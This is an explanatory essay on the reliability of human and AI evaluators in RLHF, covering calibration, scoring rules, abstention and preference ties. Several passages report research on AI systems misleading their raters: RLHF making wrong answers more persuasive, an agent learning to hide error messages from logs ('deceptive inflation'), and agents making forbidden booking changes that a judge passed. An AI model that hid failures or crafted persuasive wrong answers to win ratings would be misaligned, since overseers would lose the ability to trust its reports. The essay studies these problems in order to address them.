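
In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems. During training, the software had cut each story to about a tenth of its typical length. They estimate that this removed the information needed to answer in about 87% of cases. The reward models were not given the stories. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not indicate when it had done so.

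Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original set-up. So the missing text and the older model both seem to have contributed to the original result. They did not repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had lost part of their text, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

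Wen and colleagues replied in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a forum version of the critique, that many developers cut long texts to save computing power. They had deliberately kept the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. That is a fair picture of some evaluators, but the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice. The experiment supports the narrower claim that training can make wrong answers more persuasive to real people if the reward cannot depend on the truth. It provides little evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs.

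*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some later evidence of the same pattern. It measured how RLHF changed an AI assistant's answers. After RLHF, evaluators gave a perfect rating to more than 80% of the assistant's responses, a much larger share than before. On a test about recommending products, the assistant also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. The problem grew as the ratings rose, as in the table of optimisation strengths.

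### An AI judge whose errors ran one way

Many companies now use language models as evaluators. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied 2,160 simulated conversations in which an AI agent handled requests from airline or shop customers and could change their bookings or orders. A small OpenAI model judged from each conversation whether the agent had done its job. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations, and Im used their labels to estimate the model's errors over the whole set.

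In 39.9% of all cases, the judge passed a conversation that the people failed, and in 1.8% it failed one that they passed. Since people would have failed about 43% of the conversations, the judge approved more than nine in ten of the failures, along with about 97% of the successes. By the measure in *Rate or Fate?*, these two approval rates differ by only about 4 points, so a model trained on the verdicts would have had almost nothing to learn from. Im did not use the verdicts for training, and 120 conversations give only a rough estimate.

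Asking the judge again would not have helped, because it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. That consistency might reassure a company that had no human labels to compare with the verdicts. In eleven of the labelled conversations, the agent had made a change that the rules forbade, such as cancelling a booking that could not be cancelled. These conversations were polite and ended smoothly, and the judge passed all eleven, even when it was given the rules.

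The strongest judge Im tried, GPT-5.6 Sol, made errors in both directions about equally often (13% each), though it still passed six of the eleven forbidden changes. With the rules in its prompt, it caught all eleven but also failed 40 of 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. An AI judge's tendency to err towards approval can therefore change with the model and the instructions, so a company has to measure it for the judge it uses.

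### Evaluators who see only part of the work

An evaluator can also be unable to judge because they cannot see the relevant facts. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem using the example of an AI agent that installs software. The evaluator sees only the log, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log does not mention a program, either the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the failure.

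Suppose that leaving the computer alone is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because hidden failures are harder to repair. An evaluator who sees a log with no errors, and thinks there is a probability p that it conceals a failure, will value it at −6p. If p is 20%, that value is −1.2, so the evaluator rates the hidden failure above a visible one, even though it is worse. This happens whenever p is below 5/6.

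Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent gets a better rating by making evaluators overestimate its work more than they would have overestimated the truly best behaviour. It can learn to do this without anyone programming it to deceive, because it only has to try the command during training and receive higher ratings.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem, overjustification. If the evaluator doubts that a silent log means success, the agent can earn a better rating by producing a long, detailed log that nobody wants to read. It corrects the evaluator's low opinion, but at a cost to the real quality of the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if evaluators' ratings lead training away from the truly best behaviour, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. (The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees,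 and that the best behaviour does not also look best to the evaluator.)

The evaluator in this example knows that the log is incomplete, and a p of 20% may have been accurate when training began. But once the agent has learned to hide every failure, a silent log means something different, and an evaluator who still assumes 20% is wrong. An evaluator who once recognised the limits of their judgment can therefore stop recognising them as the system changes. Lang and colleagues note that this problem would disappear if the evaluator always knew exactly how the agent behaved.

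### When admitting ignorance changes nothing

Evaluators A and C from the running example give identical verdicts, but A knows which forty answers they cannot judge and C does not. If the company keeps only the verdicts, A's self-knowledge makes no difference. If it drops A's forty guesses, it has 60 labels left, with a 5% error rate. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, these are as useful as about 49 perfect labels, while C's hundred labels, with a 23% error rate, are as useful as about 29. If C's mistakes are random, failing to recognise them mainly wastes money.

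Recognised incompetence can also do serious harm if evaluators have to answer anyway. Suppose 40% of evaluators know they can't tell X from Y, and the rest prefer X, the better answer, 80% of the time. If the 40% choose at random, X gets 68% of the labels, the same share as if all evaluators preferred X 80% of the time and 20% of their labels were randomly flipped. But people who have to choose may all rely on the same clue. If the 40% all pick the longer answer, and that is Y, X gets only 48% of the labels and loses. The reward model then learns to prefer length, even though the evaluators who chose by length knew they were guessing.

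Deferring to a machine carries the same risk. If many evaluators lean towards an AI's answer whenever a question is too hard for them, as one of Recchia and colleagues' participants did, the company trains its model on AI judgments that look like human ones. Leaving out answers that evaluators can't judge is safer, but the reward model will still score such answers by extrapolating from cases that people could judge. The language model may then learn to produce answers of this kind that score well for bad reasons.

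### Correcting a systematic error

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, can be corrected by someone who knows the pattern. Shapira and colleagues show how to do this for sycophancy. They subtract a penalty from the score of answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. Of all the ways to prevent that increase, this one changes the trained model least. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and it cannot correct a bias that nobody has identified.

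Lang and colleagues tried something similar for evaluators who see only part of the work. In four toy cases, they gave the learning method an exact description of what the evaluator believed on seeing each log. Three of the four agents then learned the best behaviour, which none of them had done without the correction. The fourth still hid its errors. A successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had used the hiding command, so the evaluator's ratings could not show whether using it was preferable. Knowing that an evaluator has a blind spot therefore doesn't always reveal what the evaluator is missing. The correction also requires an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs, which nobody has for a real evaluator.

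*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, deals with the harder case in which people are wrong about some small share of questions but nobody knows which. It proposes that, in debates between AI systems, the debater who attacks a claim be allowed to replace the human judge's answers to any questions it chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. A claim then wins only if it has an argument that would still hold despite that many human errors.

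It is hard to decide which questions to count. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer almost every debate into that 1%. Someone also has to choose ε. One suggestion in the post's discussion is to estimate it by giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, but this works only where such a team can find the right answer.

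## Asking evaluators how sure they are

A company can ask its evaluators which of their own verdicts they doubt before it pays a larger team to look for doubtful ones. A label alone doesn't record an evaluator's doubt, so training treats a property lawyer's informed choice and a tenant's guess the same way.

Suppose each evaluator also reports a confidence c in the preference. Developers can then train the reward model to minimise

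loss = −[c × ln P + (1 − c) × ln(1 − P)]

where P is the probability that the reward model gives to that preference. The loss is smallest when P equals c. The lawyer's 95% therefore pulls the scores towards a gap of about 2.9 points, while a tenant's 50% pulls them level.

A soft label is a label that carries a probability. Researchers have often built soft labels by pooling yes-or-no labels from many people, but *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) asked each person for probabilities directly. The blood-cell classifier in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* was trained on the average probability that skilled annotators gave to each cell being cancerous, after correcting for miscalibration, and it classified 94% of the cells correctly. But soft labels are only as good as the reports behind them, and a tenant who mistakenly reports 95% has as much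 influence as the lawyer.

### Sliders, words and bets

In one common format, the evaluator gives a verdict and then a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100%. In another, the evaluator gives a single number from 0% to 100%, the probability that the answer is correct, which implies both a verdict and a confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a slider whose midpoint separated the two verdicts, so moving further to either side meant greater confidence. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) showed no marker on its slider until the participant clicked, so that no starting position could influence the response.

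The choice of scale affects what a researcher can conclude. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) uses the example of a doctor who predicts a baby's sex. An evaluator might similarly report either a 75% or a 25% chance that each answer is correct, and be right about those chances. On the 0–100% scale, these reports clearly separate good answers from bad ones. But a 25% chance that an answer is correct is the same as 75% confidence that it is wrong, so the evaluator is equally confident in every verdict, and that confidence doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. An evaluator can therefore score high for discrimination on the first scale and, like evaluator B, have no metacognitive sensitivity.

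Some evaluators find it unnatural to express their confidence as a number. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) describes an alternative in which 480 people labelled about 70 images each and could choose "unsure" instead of a definite label. This avoids arbitrary numbers, but one person may choose "unsure" when 80% confident and another only when guessing. Phrases such as "fairly sure" have the same problem. A company can find out how often each evaluator's "fairly sure" verdicts are right if it can check enough of them.

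People can seem overconfident in one question format and underconfident in another. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, asked 70 Canadian analysts about the populations of large cities. On true-or-false statements, their average confidence was 12 points below their accuracy. When they gave ranges that they were supposed to be 90% sure of, only about 56% of the ranges contained the true figure. Both results average tests from before and after a training course. A finding that evaluators are overconfident may not carry over to a different question format.

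Developers who collect preferences could also ask how much better one answer is. As the lease example showed, a strong preference isn't the same as a confident one, and people may judge strength poorly too. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead infers strength from signals such as response time. It compares these signals only within similar groups, such as one evaluator's own judgments, which removes the difference between fast and slow readers. But developers who took a quick answer as a sign of reliability would repeat the mistake of Koriat's students, who answered misleading questions faster when they were wrong than when they were right.

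A slower way to measure confidence is to have people choose between two imaginary bets. In the version taught in the course that Kelly and Mandel studied, one bet pays $1,000 if the person's judgment is right, and the other is a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Someone who said 90% but prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should lower the number, while someone who prefers to bet on their judgment should raise it. The number is right when the two bets seem equally good.

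### Payments that make honesty the best policy

Evaluators who know how sure they are may still report something else, perhaps to look competent. A proper scoring rule is a payment or score that is highest on average when the evaluator reports their true confidence. The best-known example uses the squared distance from the Brier score as a penalty. Suppose an evaluator believes that a verdict has a probability p of being right, and reports f. The penalty is (1 − f)² if the verdict is right and f² if it is wrong, so the evaluator expects a penalty of

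p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term (f − p)² is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has a lower expected penalty than any other. Someone who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

A payment scheme can look fair and still reward evaluators for overstating their confidence. Suppose an evaluator reports confidence f in a verdict, and a company pays f dollars if the verdict is right and 1 − f dollars if it is wrong. If the evaluator's actual confidence is p, the expected payment is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)f. This rises with f whenever p is above one half, so an evaluator who is 51% sure maximizes the expected payment by claiming to be 100% sure.

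Even under a proper scoring rule, a person who dislikes risk may shade their reports towards 50% to make their earnings steadier. Caplin and colleagues dealt with this by offering a single prize. Their 732 participants looked at photographs of 160 people and gave the probability that each was over 21. The researchers then picked one photograph at random, and the participant's score on it determined their chance of winning $5. People want the best chance of winning a fixed prize whatever their attitude to risk, so they have no reason to shade their reports. The researchers told participants that honesty gave them the best chance, but left out most of the details of the rule.

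Proper scoring rules penalize small distortions only slightly. A report that is 10 percentage points off adds only 0.01 to the expected quadratic penalty. In the blood-cell experiment, each participant's chance of a $4 bonus was one minus their Brier score in the final test, so an error of that size cost them four cents on average. The bonus went to 77% of participants, and somebody who entered 50% for every cell would have had a 75% chance of winning it.

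A larger limitation is that these rules reward honesty about a belief, whether or not the belief is sound. Payment can stop evaluators from hiding their doubts, but evaluator C sincerely believes that each verdict has a 95% chance of being right, so 95% is C's best report under every proper rule.

### A scheme that rewarded certainty

Wen and colleagues paid students in the programming half of their study according to whether their verdicts were right and how confident they said they were. A right verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong one earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" always earned $2. The average payment for reporting a given confidence depends on how likely the student's verdict is to be right.

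| Student's true belief | Claims 100% | Claims 75% | Says "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 95% | $8.60 | $3.90 | $2.00 |

A student who believed a verdict had probability p of being right would earn an average of 1 + 8p dollars by claiming 100% certainty and 2 + 2p dollars by claiming 75%. The first amount is larger whenever p is above one sixth. Students could choose the verdict they thought more likely, so p was never below one half, and claiming certainty always paid best. A student with no idea whether a program worked could expect more than double the payment for "unsure" by guessing and claiming to be certain.

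Wen and colleagues warned that the rule was not proper because they had meant it to discourage 50% answers. In the reading half of the study, evaluators earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one regardless of the confidence they reported, so they had no financial reason to report it honestly or dishonestly.

However, the incentives evidently didn't determine what the students reported, since the rise in their confident false approvals came mainly from reports of 75% confidence, which never paid best. Perhaps the students did not work out the average payoffs, or preferred to be honest. The incentives were still bad enough to make the numbers hard to interpret.

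A quadratic scheme with the same highest and lowest payments would pay $8.50 or $4.50 at 75% confidence, and $7 for "unsure". With a belief of 50%, claiming 100%, claiming 75% and saying "unsure" would then earn $5, $6.50 and $7 on average, so honesty would pay best. But a student could also earn $7 per program without reading any of them. If a company wants to pay $9 for a confident right verdict and only $2 for "unsure", it has to take at least $5 from anyone who is confidently wrong. Otherwise a pure guesser, who would be right half the time, would still gain by claiming certainty. Few evaluators would accept a job in which they could lose money, which may be why researchers settle for improper schemes. (Designing payments for skipping a case raises further problems.)

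### What training changes

If evaluators are honestly wrong about how much they know, a company might try to teach them better calibration, but the kind of feedback matters a great deal. Stone and Opel asked 84 students with little knowledge of art history to judge which of two periods an artwork came from. After 100 slides, one group saw a graph of their own calibration. An experimenter discussed it with them for a few minutes and advised them in particular to avoid extreme probabilities without good reason. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on art history and practised on 20 slides. A third got neither. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The table gives the results for the harder half of the slides.

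| | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal feedback | 19 → 11 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Art lecture | 18 → 18 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Neither | 19 → 17 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |

Discrimination here is the resolution term of the Brier score, so higher is better. Personal feedback made the students less overconfident but did not help them tell the periods apart. The lecture did help with that, but it did not reduce their overconfidence. On the easier slides, it even increased overconfidence from 4 points to 11, although the students got more answers right, apparently because they overestimated how much they had learned.

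On the easier slides, the feedback group went from 4 points of overconfidence to 2 points of underconfidence. That error is harmless, but it suggests that these students had mainly learned to lower their stated confidence. Kelly and Mandel found clearer evidence of this with the intelligence analysts, who took a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. It included calibration tests, personal results, the exercise with two bets, and practice in imagining why a judgment might be wrong. Afterwards, the analysts' ranges contained the true figure more often. But on true-or-false statements, where they had already been underconfident, they became more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

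The course would have looked very successful if Kelly and Mandel had tested only the ranges. The study had no untrained group, so something else might have contributed to the change. But an analyst who had become better at monitoring their own judgments should have gained confidence where it was too low. The course materials also said much more about overconfidence than about underconfidence, and a more balanced course might do better.

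Personal feedback can still help people who are known to be overconfident. Stone and Opel describe a 1980 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of eleven sessions, then discussed their calibration with a researcher. Their calibration clearly improved, and most of the improvement seems to have come from the first session.

Automatic feedback has a weaker record. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. Some learned after each answer whether they were right. Others also saw a score based on a proper scoring rule, and learned after each block of questions whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. Neither group became better calibrated. Feedback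 may work better when somebody explains the results and suggests what to do about them, as the researchers did in the more successful studies.

Simple feedback sometimes helps. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, gave about half of 518 people the right answer after every trial of a visual task. This improved their calibration, perhaps because the trials were so alike that people could learn roughly how often they were right. But even after seven days of training, their metacognitive sensitivity had not changed, meaning they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

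An earlier attempt to help people judge their own performance when working with AI shows how hard such training is to evaluate. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), people solved logic problems with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. Some participants then took a short tutorial that gave the correct answers to four problems and explained their mistakes. Of these, 87 had misjudged their score on the first six questions. Their average error in guessing their score fell from 1.67 questions on those six to 1.14 on the next six. However, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had first underestimated themselves, and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves.

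He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial led the first group to feel superior to the AI and to reject good advice. But luck, which also complicated the Dunning–Kruger studies, could produce much of the same pattern. People who did unusually well on the first six questions would probably have done worse on the next six even without the tutorial. The improvement in self-assessment has the same weakness, because the comparison includes only people who misjudged themselves the first time. When the researchers compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no significant difference in final accuracy or in how well people used the AI's advice.

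### Copying an AI's confidence

People can also pick up a level of confidence from an AI. The 300 novices in the blood-cell experiment all practised with the same classifier, then took a final test on their own. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original, overly cautious probabilities, another saw probabilities that matched its 94% accuracy, and a third saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous". Only the group that saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated.

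That group had plenty of room to improve. At first, nearly half of all participants' judgments put the chance of cancer at 10% or less or at 90% or more, although participants classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. According to the researchers' fitted curve, when a typical participant in the cautious group initially reported a 95% chance of cancer, the true chance was about 73%. In the final test, it was about 83%. The well-calibrated display did not give participants an example of caution to follow, because an AI that is right 94% of the time should usually report high confidence.

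The cautious group copied the AI's overall caution but did not learn which cells deserved more doubt. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers adjusted for each person's general tendency to exaggerate. The adjusted judgments had become slightly more informative by about the same amount in all three groups, including the one that had seen no probabilities. The experiment took about an hour, and nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

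Li and colleagues found that the same process can do harm. They asked 270 people to predict from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants worked alone on 40 cases, then on 40 with an AI, then on 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was also 80%, while participants working alone were right 64% of the time. Their confidence followed the AI's and stayed closer to it afterwards. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence would make their calibration worse.

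The AI was well calibrated, but its 80% figure described its own accuracy, not the participants'. Before using the AI, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). By the last stage, this correlation had nearly disappeared (0.03). Since everyone worked with the AI, the experiment can't rule out that practice alone raised some people's confidence, though their accuracy didn't change.

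The timing of the question matters too. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants' average confidence differed from the AI's by about 8 points before they saw its prediction and 3 points afterwards. If a company asks evaluators how sure they are only after showing them an AI's confidence, their answers will partly reflect the AI's confidence rather than their own.

### Who gains from help

In the experiment with photographs, Caplin and colleagues gave some participants an AI's estimates for half of the faces. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Seeing its estimates raised participants' accuracy by 7 points, from about 65%, but 68% of those who saw them would have done better by copying every estimate. Four in five participants were overconfident when working alone.

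Less accurate people gained more from the AI, and among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more. People with low ability who knew it gained nearly 10 points, while skilled people who misjudged their skill gained only about 3. Overconfident participants lost most on the faces that the AI judged correctly, presumably because they overruled it, whereas underconfident participants lost most on the faces it got wrong. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone were perfectly calibrated, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers by nearly twice as much.

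That estimate assumes that people whose calibration improved would behave like those who were already well calibrated. The researchers assigned the AI at random but not calibration, so better-calibrated people may have differed in other ways. The result did hold after allowing for scores on a reasoning test. Their measure of calibration compares only average confidence with average accuracy, so evaluator B would get a perfect score. So knowing how accurate they are overall may be enough for people to make better use of an AI, even if they can't tell which of their answers are wrong.

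### What a formula can correct

A company can use arithmetic to achieve much of what calibration training does. For example, it can treat each of evaluator C's 95% reports as 77%, or use a formula to adjust a whole range of reports before combining them with other people's. To do this, the company needs checked verdicts on the same kind of work. It also has to redo the adjustment if the evaluator starts using the scale differently, for instance after a course or a month of working with a confident AI.

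The correction comes too late for decisions that evaluators make themselves. Changing C's 95% to 77% in a spreadsheet afterwards will not lead C to look up a statute, ask for a lawyer or accept an AI's objection. For such decisions, the evaluator's own confidence has to change, so training may be worth paying for.

No such formula can improve metacognitive sensitivity, as the comparison of B and C showed. To separate a right verdict from a wrong one with the same reported confidence, the company needs new information, either from someone else or from an evaluator who has learned more about the subject.

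The art lecture improved the students' discrimination but left them overconfident, so it would make sense to teach the subject and correct the reports afterwards. However, Stone and Opel measured discrimination on the 0–100% scale, where it also rises when people simply make better judgments. The students who heard the lecture went from 57% right answers to 71% on the harder slides, so they had become better at dating art. The measure can't show whether they had also become better at knowing which of their remaining answers were wrong.

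## Letting evaluators abstain or refer a case

An evaluator who doubts a verdict can also decline to give one. Researchers call this abstention, or deferral if the case then goes to another evaluator, human or machine. The tenant who says a lawyer should look at the lease is declining to judge it and suggesting a referral. Lawyers cost money, so a company has to decide how much doubt justifies a referral.

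### Chow's rule

Let a wrong verdict cost 1 and a referral cost d, in the same units, and suppose that the expert who receives the case is always right. An evaluator with confidence c has a 1 − c chance of being wrong, so giving the verdict costs 1 − c on average. Referring the case is cheaper when

1 − c > d, or c < 1 − d

This is Chow's rule, which dates from a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. When there are only two possible verdicts, confidence never falls below 50%, so referring a case is never worthwhile if the penalty for it is more than half the penalty for an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. If d is 0.2, the decision depends only on whether confidence exceeds 80%, so 88% and 96% lead to the same result. An evaluator who would struggle to give an exact figure may still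 be able to tell whether their confidence is above 80%.

Suppose each error by evaluators A, B and C costs $100 and each referral costs $20, so d is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%.

| Evaluator | Cases referred | Cost of referrals | Errors left | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $800 | 3 | $300 | $1,100 |
| B | 100 | $2,000 | 0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| C | 0 | $0 | 23 | $2,300 | $2,300 |

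All three would have given the same verdicts. B's accurate figure of 77% lets a company make the better choice between checking everything and checking nothing, but the company could do the same if it already knew B's error rate. A saves a further $900 by identifying which cases to refer. C never uses the option, so it gains nothing from it.

The value of A's self-knowledge depends on the price of a referral. If a referral costs less than $5, the company should refer every answer, even those on which A is 95% sure. It should refer none if the price is above $50, even when A is only 50% sure. Between those prices, A's confidence reports save money. The saving is largest at $23, where using A costs $1,220 and using either B or C costs $2,300.

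Experts make mistakes. If the expert is wrong on 10% of the referred cases, each referral costs $30 on average instead of $20, and the threshold falls to 70%. Errors can also differ in cost. Suppose a false approval costs $100, rejecting a correct answer costs $40, and the expert is again always right. An evaluator who thinks the answer has a probability p of being correct expects to lose 100(1 − p) dollars by approving it and 40p by rejecting it, so they should approve above 80%, reject below 50% and refer in between. Someone who is 75% sure that an answer is right should therefore refer it, while someone who is only 60% sure that it is wrong should reject it.

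Chow's rule assumes that the evaluator's confidence is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A company whose evaluators are more overconfident when they approve than when they reject could require more confidence for an approval. No threshold can help with C, who reports 95% every time, because C would refer either every case or none.

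### Risk and coverage

Companies often don't know what an error costs. They can still draw a risk–coverage curve, which shows how many errors remain if an evaluator judges only the cases they feel surest about. Sort the verdicts by confidence, keep the most confident ones, and calculate

coverage = verdicts kept ÷ all cases

risk = wrong verdicts kept ÷ verdicts kept

A's risk is 5% up to a coverage of 60%. Each verdict beyond that is as likely to be wrong as right, so the risk rises to 16% at 80% coverage and 23% at full coverage. For B and C the risk is 23% at any coverage, because nothing in their reports indicates which verdicts to drop first. A company that could accept a 10% error rate could let A judge about 67 of the hundred cases. Dropping the less confident verdicts halved the error rate of Khan and colleagues' debate judges.

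A low risk means little without the coverage, because almost any evaluator can achieve one by judging only ten easy cases. Like AUROC2, the curve also uses only the order of the confidence reports. If A began reporting 99% on the sixty answers and 90% on the forty, the curve would stay the same, but A would no longer refer any cases at an 80% threshold. So a good curve shows that an evaluator's confidence could be used to pick the right cases to refer, but the evaluator may still not refer them.

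### Paying people to skip honestly

People who label data online usually earn money for every question they answer, so they guess when they don't know. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, added an "I'm not sure" button and designed a payment that makes it worth using. The company mixes in a few test questions whose answers it knows, without marking them, and bases the payment on those. If M is the highest possible payment and T is the confidence below which people should skip, then

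payment = M × T^(number of test questions skipped)

as long as no test answer is wrong. A single wrong one reduces the payment to zero. With a T of 50%, three test questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the worker starts with 10 cents, doubles it with each right answer and loses everything with a wrong one.

Answering a test question instead of skipping it multiplies the payment by 1/T if the answer is right and by zero if it is wrong. For a worker who is right with probability p, the average multiplier is p/T, which exceeds 1 only when p exceeds T. If the company sets T at 1 − d, workers who want to maximize their average pay will follow Chow's rule.

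Instead of taking everything away over one mistake, a gentler scheme could add up a payment for each question, with M/3 for a right answer, T times that for a skip and nothing for a mistake. Honest skipping would still be the best policy, but someone who guesses on two-option questions would earn 40 cents on average in the example, compared with 10 under the multiplying scheme. Shah and Zhou prove that their multiplying scheme is the only one that rewards honest skipping and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted test answers are all wrong.

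They tested it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with nine tasks such as labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 people worked under the usual payment per correct answer, 35 under the skipping scheme, and 35 under a version with several levels of confidence. People who could skip got far fewer of the questions they attempted wrong, at a similar or lower total cost. Majority votes among 3 to 11 workers also contained fewer errors in most cases, often half as many or fewer.

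The skipping group had both a skip button and a new payment scheme, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The button alone may account for most of the improvement, because Shah and Zhou doubted that people would fully understand the payment scheme after a few minutes, and they didn't expect moderate changes in the amounts paid to matter much.

Like the scoring rules for confidence, the scheme can't correct people who misjudge themselves. Suppose T is 80%, the maximum is $1, and the company draws three test questions at random from the running example. On average, A earns about 70 cents and C about 46. Skipping every question would earn C 51 cents, but C expects to earn 86 cents by answering and so sees no reason to skip. A run of zero payments might eventually change C's mind.

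A lazy evaluator can also earn those 51 cents without reading anything. With ten test questions the figure falls to 11 cents, but ten is a lot to ask if each takes twenty minutes, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. The large swings in pay are also a problem for slow work. Shah and Zhou argue that they even out for people who do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, but they don't for a lawyer who reviews five memos.

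### Which cases people skip

People who can abstain do so more often when a case is hard. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, analysed the responses of ten annotators who sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by product and could decline to label any of them. They measured difficulty by a classifier's uncertainty. The annotators labelled 97.2% of the easiest tenth of the complaints and 82.7% of the hardest tenth.

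The trend is in the right direction, but even in the hardest tenth the annotators labelled more than four complaints in five. All ten saw the same complaints, but some labelled about 75% of them and others 97%. The difference might reflect knowledge, caution or effort, and we can't tell which from the rates alone. An annotator who skips a quarter of the cases may be like the law student in the lease example, who could judge the cases but doesn't think they can. If so, each of those referrals costs the company $20 without saving it anything.

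Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan studied active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the cases that people should label next. Such algorithms often pick the cases that the classifier finds most uncertain, which people tend to decline. In a simulation where labelers were much less likely to answer when in doubt, these algorithms got labels for only about 20% of their requests. The researchers' own method treats an abstention as evidence that the case is a close call. On the complaints, it slightly lowered the final error rate, from 23.2% to 23.1%, compared with a method that allowed for missing answers but did not use them as evidence. With few requests, asking about the most uncertain cases still worked best.

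The analysis can't show whether the annotators skipped the complaints they would have got wrong, because it replaced their labels with the official categories. It does show that skipped labels are not missing at random, a problem that Shah and Zhou also raise. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of the sixty answers that A can judge and 50% of the forty that A can't. Its true accuracy is 74%, but an estimate based only on the cases A was willing to judge will be near 90%. The company can correct the estimate by sending a random sample of the skipped cases to an expert.

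### What datasets do with ties

Evaluators comparing two answers for a preference dataset sometimes can't choose between them. Many interfaces let them mark a tie, and developers then drop the ties, turn them into soft labels, or model them separately.

Dropping ties is common. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models, who discarded pairs of similar responses. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, also leaves out ties when calculating how many votes it takes to tell two chatbots apart, and calls the result a best case. If 40 people prefer one answer, 30 prefer the other and 30 see a tie, the first answer wins 57% of the votes without the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a vote for each side. Ties are most frequent in close comparisons, so dropping them exaggerates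 the smallest differences.

Dropping ties from the training data can also make a reward model's scores less reliable. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, explains that training only on wins and losses does not constrain the scores of equally good outputs. The reward model may by accident score some of them much higher than others, and the video generator will then drift towards those. Training on ties as well evens out these scores.

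The usual way to make soft labels from ties is to count each tie as half a vote for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts four datasets this way. An answer that gets two votes and one tie is labeled 83%. Three ties give a label of 50%, but so do three votes for each answer, so the label doesn't show whether the evaluators had no preference or disagreed. One of the datasets pools votes from ordinary workers and experts, so an expert's finding that two answers are equally good counts the same as a tie from a layperson who couldn't decide.

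Other developers change the formula that links scores to preferences. The usual one allows only a win or a loss. A version that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 assumes that judges can't perceive differences smaller than a threshold α, so that

P(answer 1 wins) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂ − α))

Swapping the scores gives the chance that answer 2 wins, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With α at 1.1, two equally good answers tie half the time. An answer that is two points ahead wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. Under the usual formula, it wins 88% of the time and loses 12%.

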